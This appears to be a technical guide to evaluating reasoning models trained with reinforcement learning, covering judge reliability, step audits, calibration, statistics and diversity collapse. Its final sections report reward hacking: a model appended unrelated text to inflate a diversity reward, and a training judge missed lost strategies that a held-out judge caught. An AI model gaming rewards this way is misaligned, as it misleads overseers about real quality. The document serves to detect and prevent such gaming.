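Judge-based counts are more trustworthy when the judge is blinded or when the counts are compared with a human reference set. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), one model summarised each solution and another sorted the shuffled summaries without knowing which training method had produced them or whether the answers were correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a reference set of human strategies from the online community Art of Problem Solving. All four models tested had high accuracy but found fewer distinct valid strategies than the reference set contained, and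 more sampling narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Checking the reasoning and the confidence

For the matching test, an evaluator can use the retrieval accuracy that Wang and colleagues developed to detect template collapse. The questions should be similar to each other, or else a mention of the topic could be enough for a match.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer by giving a second model the question and the reasoning and asking it to work out the answer. An evaluator using this test should remove the stated answer from the reasoning and check how often the second model answers correctly when given only the question.

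A step audit checks the intermediate steps of a solution for mistakes. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a judge model located the first wrong step in thousands of solutions by four models. Even when the answer was correct, the solution contained an earlier error about 5% of the time for Qwen and Phi-4, 14% for Mistral and 16% for Llama.

Judge models are worst at spotting flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four of them, three trained to score individual steps. They recognised flawed reasoning 70% to 94% of the time when the answer was wrong, but only 42% to 68% of the time when it was right. An evaluator can estimate how often a judge misses errors by planting known ones in correct solutions. Using several judges also helps, though they don't always agree. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong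 Reasons* (2026), three judges scoring steps had an agreement of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For these reasons, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever possible. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited a model trained on logic problems with a reward only for the final answer. In its correct solutions, 94.6% of the roughly 89,000 steps were valid, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on worked proofs. Outcome rewards can therefore produce mostly sound reasoning, but at about 50 steps per solution, each correct solution still contains two to three invalid steps on average.

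Token entropy may help choose which solutions to audit first. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that average entropy barely separated right solutions from wrong ones, but wrong ones had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden rises in entropy. The paper's score adds up these rises without adjusting for length, so wrong solutions may score higher partly because they are longer.

Calibration is simpler to check. If a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 72 right, it is overconfident by 18 points, and the evaluator can compare that gap before and after training. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts calibration to repeated sampling, so that confidence should match the share of attempts at a question that succeed. A well-calibrated confidence p also predicts pass@k, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Token probabilities need a separate check, because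 entropy collapse can raise them for both right and wrong answers.

### How large a difference has to be

Results vary with the choice of problems, the samples drawn for each problem and the training run. Error bars often cover only one of these sources of variation. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, states that its error bars reflect variation across problems but not across repeated samples. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) says that the usual error bars are unreliable on small benchmarks and recommends Bayesian intervals or others designed for small samples.

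The base and trained models should attempt the same problems, and the analysis should compare their results on each one. In Yue and colleagues' AIME 2024 test, the two models differed on only four problems, and the base model solved all four. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, the same model would solve all four one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence of lost coverage.

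For larger sets, an evaluator can repeatedly resample the problems, keeping the two models' results on each problem paired, and record how much the difference varies. Fu and colleagues did this for their gain of 0.37 strategies per problem and got a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.50. Training with one random seed can't show whether a difference between methods would recur in a second run. Fu and colleagues trained each model size with three seeds, and accuracy improved every time.

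### Reading the results together

Each row describes readings that can accompany a rising reward. Several rows can apply to the same run.

| Readings | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 and pass@k rise on the probe problems, and steps stay sound | Healthy: the policy solves more problems | Draw new samples for the newly solved problems |
| Token entropy falls, while coverage and strategies hold steady | Healthy: fewer mistakes or more uniform wording | Measure entropy among correct solutions only |
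| Pass@1 rises and coverage holds steady, but strategies fall | A favourite method has displaced others | Try variants on which that method fails |
| Pass@1 rises but pass@k falls at large k | The policy has nearly stopped solving some problems | Find those problems and test earlier checkpoints |
| Training reward rises, but probe accuracy stays flat | The policy is overtraining on its training problems | Stop earlier or add new problems |
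| The gain shrinks as the token limit grows | The policy finishes sooner | Compare at or above the training limit |
| Breadth was already low before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning narrowed the model | Test checkpoints from those stages |
| Token entropy is high, but reasoning can't be matched to questions | The policy writes varied templates | Change details in the question |
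| Accuracy rises, but more correct answers contain bad steps | Reasoning no longer supports some answers | Have people read a sample |
| Agreement or confidence is the reward, and true accuracy falls | The policy agrees with itself on wrong answers | Stop, and select an earlier checkpoint with labelled problems |
| A rewarded diversity score rises, but a separate strategy count doesn't | The policy exploits the diversity score | Use a judge that played no part in training |

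### When narrowing matters

Yu and colleagues use the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of strategies that comes with lower coverage at large k or worse performance on unfamiliar problems. This standard is sensible for maths, but the harm also depends on how people use the model.

Narrowing matters when a system draws many solutions and picks one. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions that had the same size and expected quality but covered different numbers of approaches. With three models, sets covering more approaches gave better results under majority voting, selection by a scoring model, and pass@k. They also fine-tuned a model to look for several approaches, which improved accuracy mainly on problems where the model could carry out each approach.

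Pass@k also matters if training will continue. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better when it started from a model whose lost pass@k they had restored.

For creative and personal questions, variety is part of what people want. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked models to recommend a city to visit. The model trained with GRPO named Tokyo 97 times in 100 and New York the other three. On contested questions, a model with so little variety may give everyone the same point of view.

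Narrowing may not matter to someone who needs one dependable answer and can't check several. For this user, the relevant measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) covers alongside pass@k. A policy that is right 95% of the time gets eight in a row right about 66% of the time, while one that is right 60% of the time does so less than 2% of the time. If the first policy always uses the same sound method, the lack of variety does not hurt this user.

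### When the diversity measure becomes a reward

A diversity measure that works for evaluation can fail once training rewards it. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues added a reward for semantic diversity to a right-or-wrong reward on GSM8K. The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add unrelated text, such as a different maths problem, which made its outputs look varied. When they reduced the diversity reward for outputs less similar to the question, the model instead added irrelevant text on a related subject.

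Developers have several ways to limit such tricks. The DIVER method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives it only to responses above a quality threshold. For images, He and colleagues similarly reserve it for good samples, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may over-exploit even a carefully designed bonus.

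These limits protect quality better than they protect breadth. When Lee and colleagues trained models with DIVER, the rewarded measures of diversity held up, but the number of approaches fell. About 81% of one late rise in textual diversity came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

Lee and colleagues then rewarded the number of approaches directly, using a Qwen model as judge during training. They tried three versions of the reward and counted approaches with both that judge and a separate GPT judge:

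| | Qwen judge, used in training | GPT judge, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| GRPO with a judge-based diversity reward | 1.66 to 1.79 | 1.43 to 1.50 |

According to the separate judge, all three versions left the policy with fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO did. The training judge rated them about the same as GRPO, so a developer relying on it would have missed the extra loss. The experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model, but the result is a good reason to keep at least one judge and a sample of human labels out of training.
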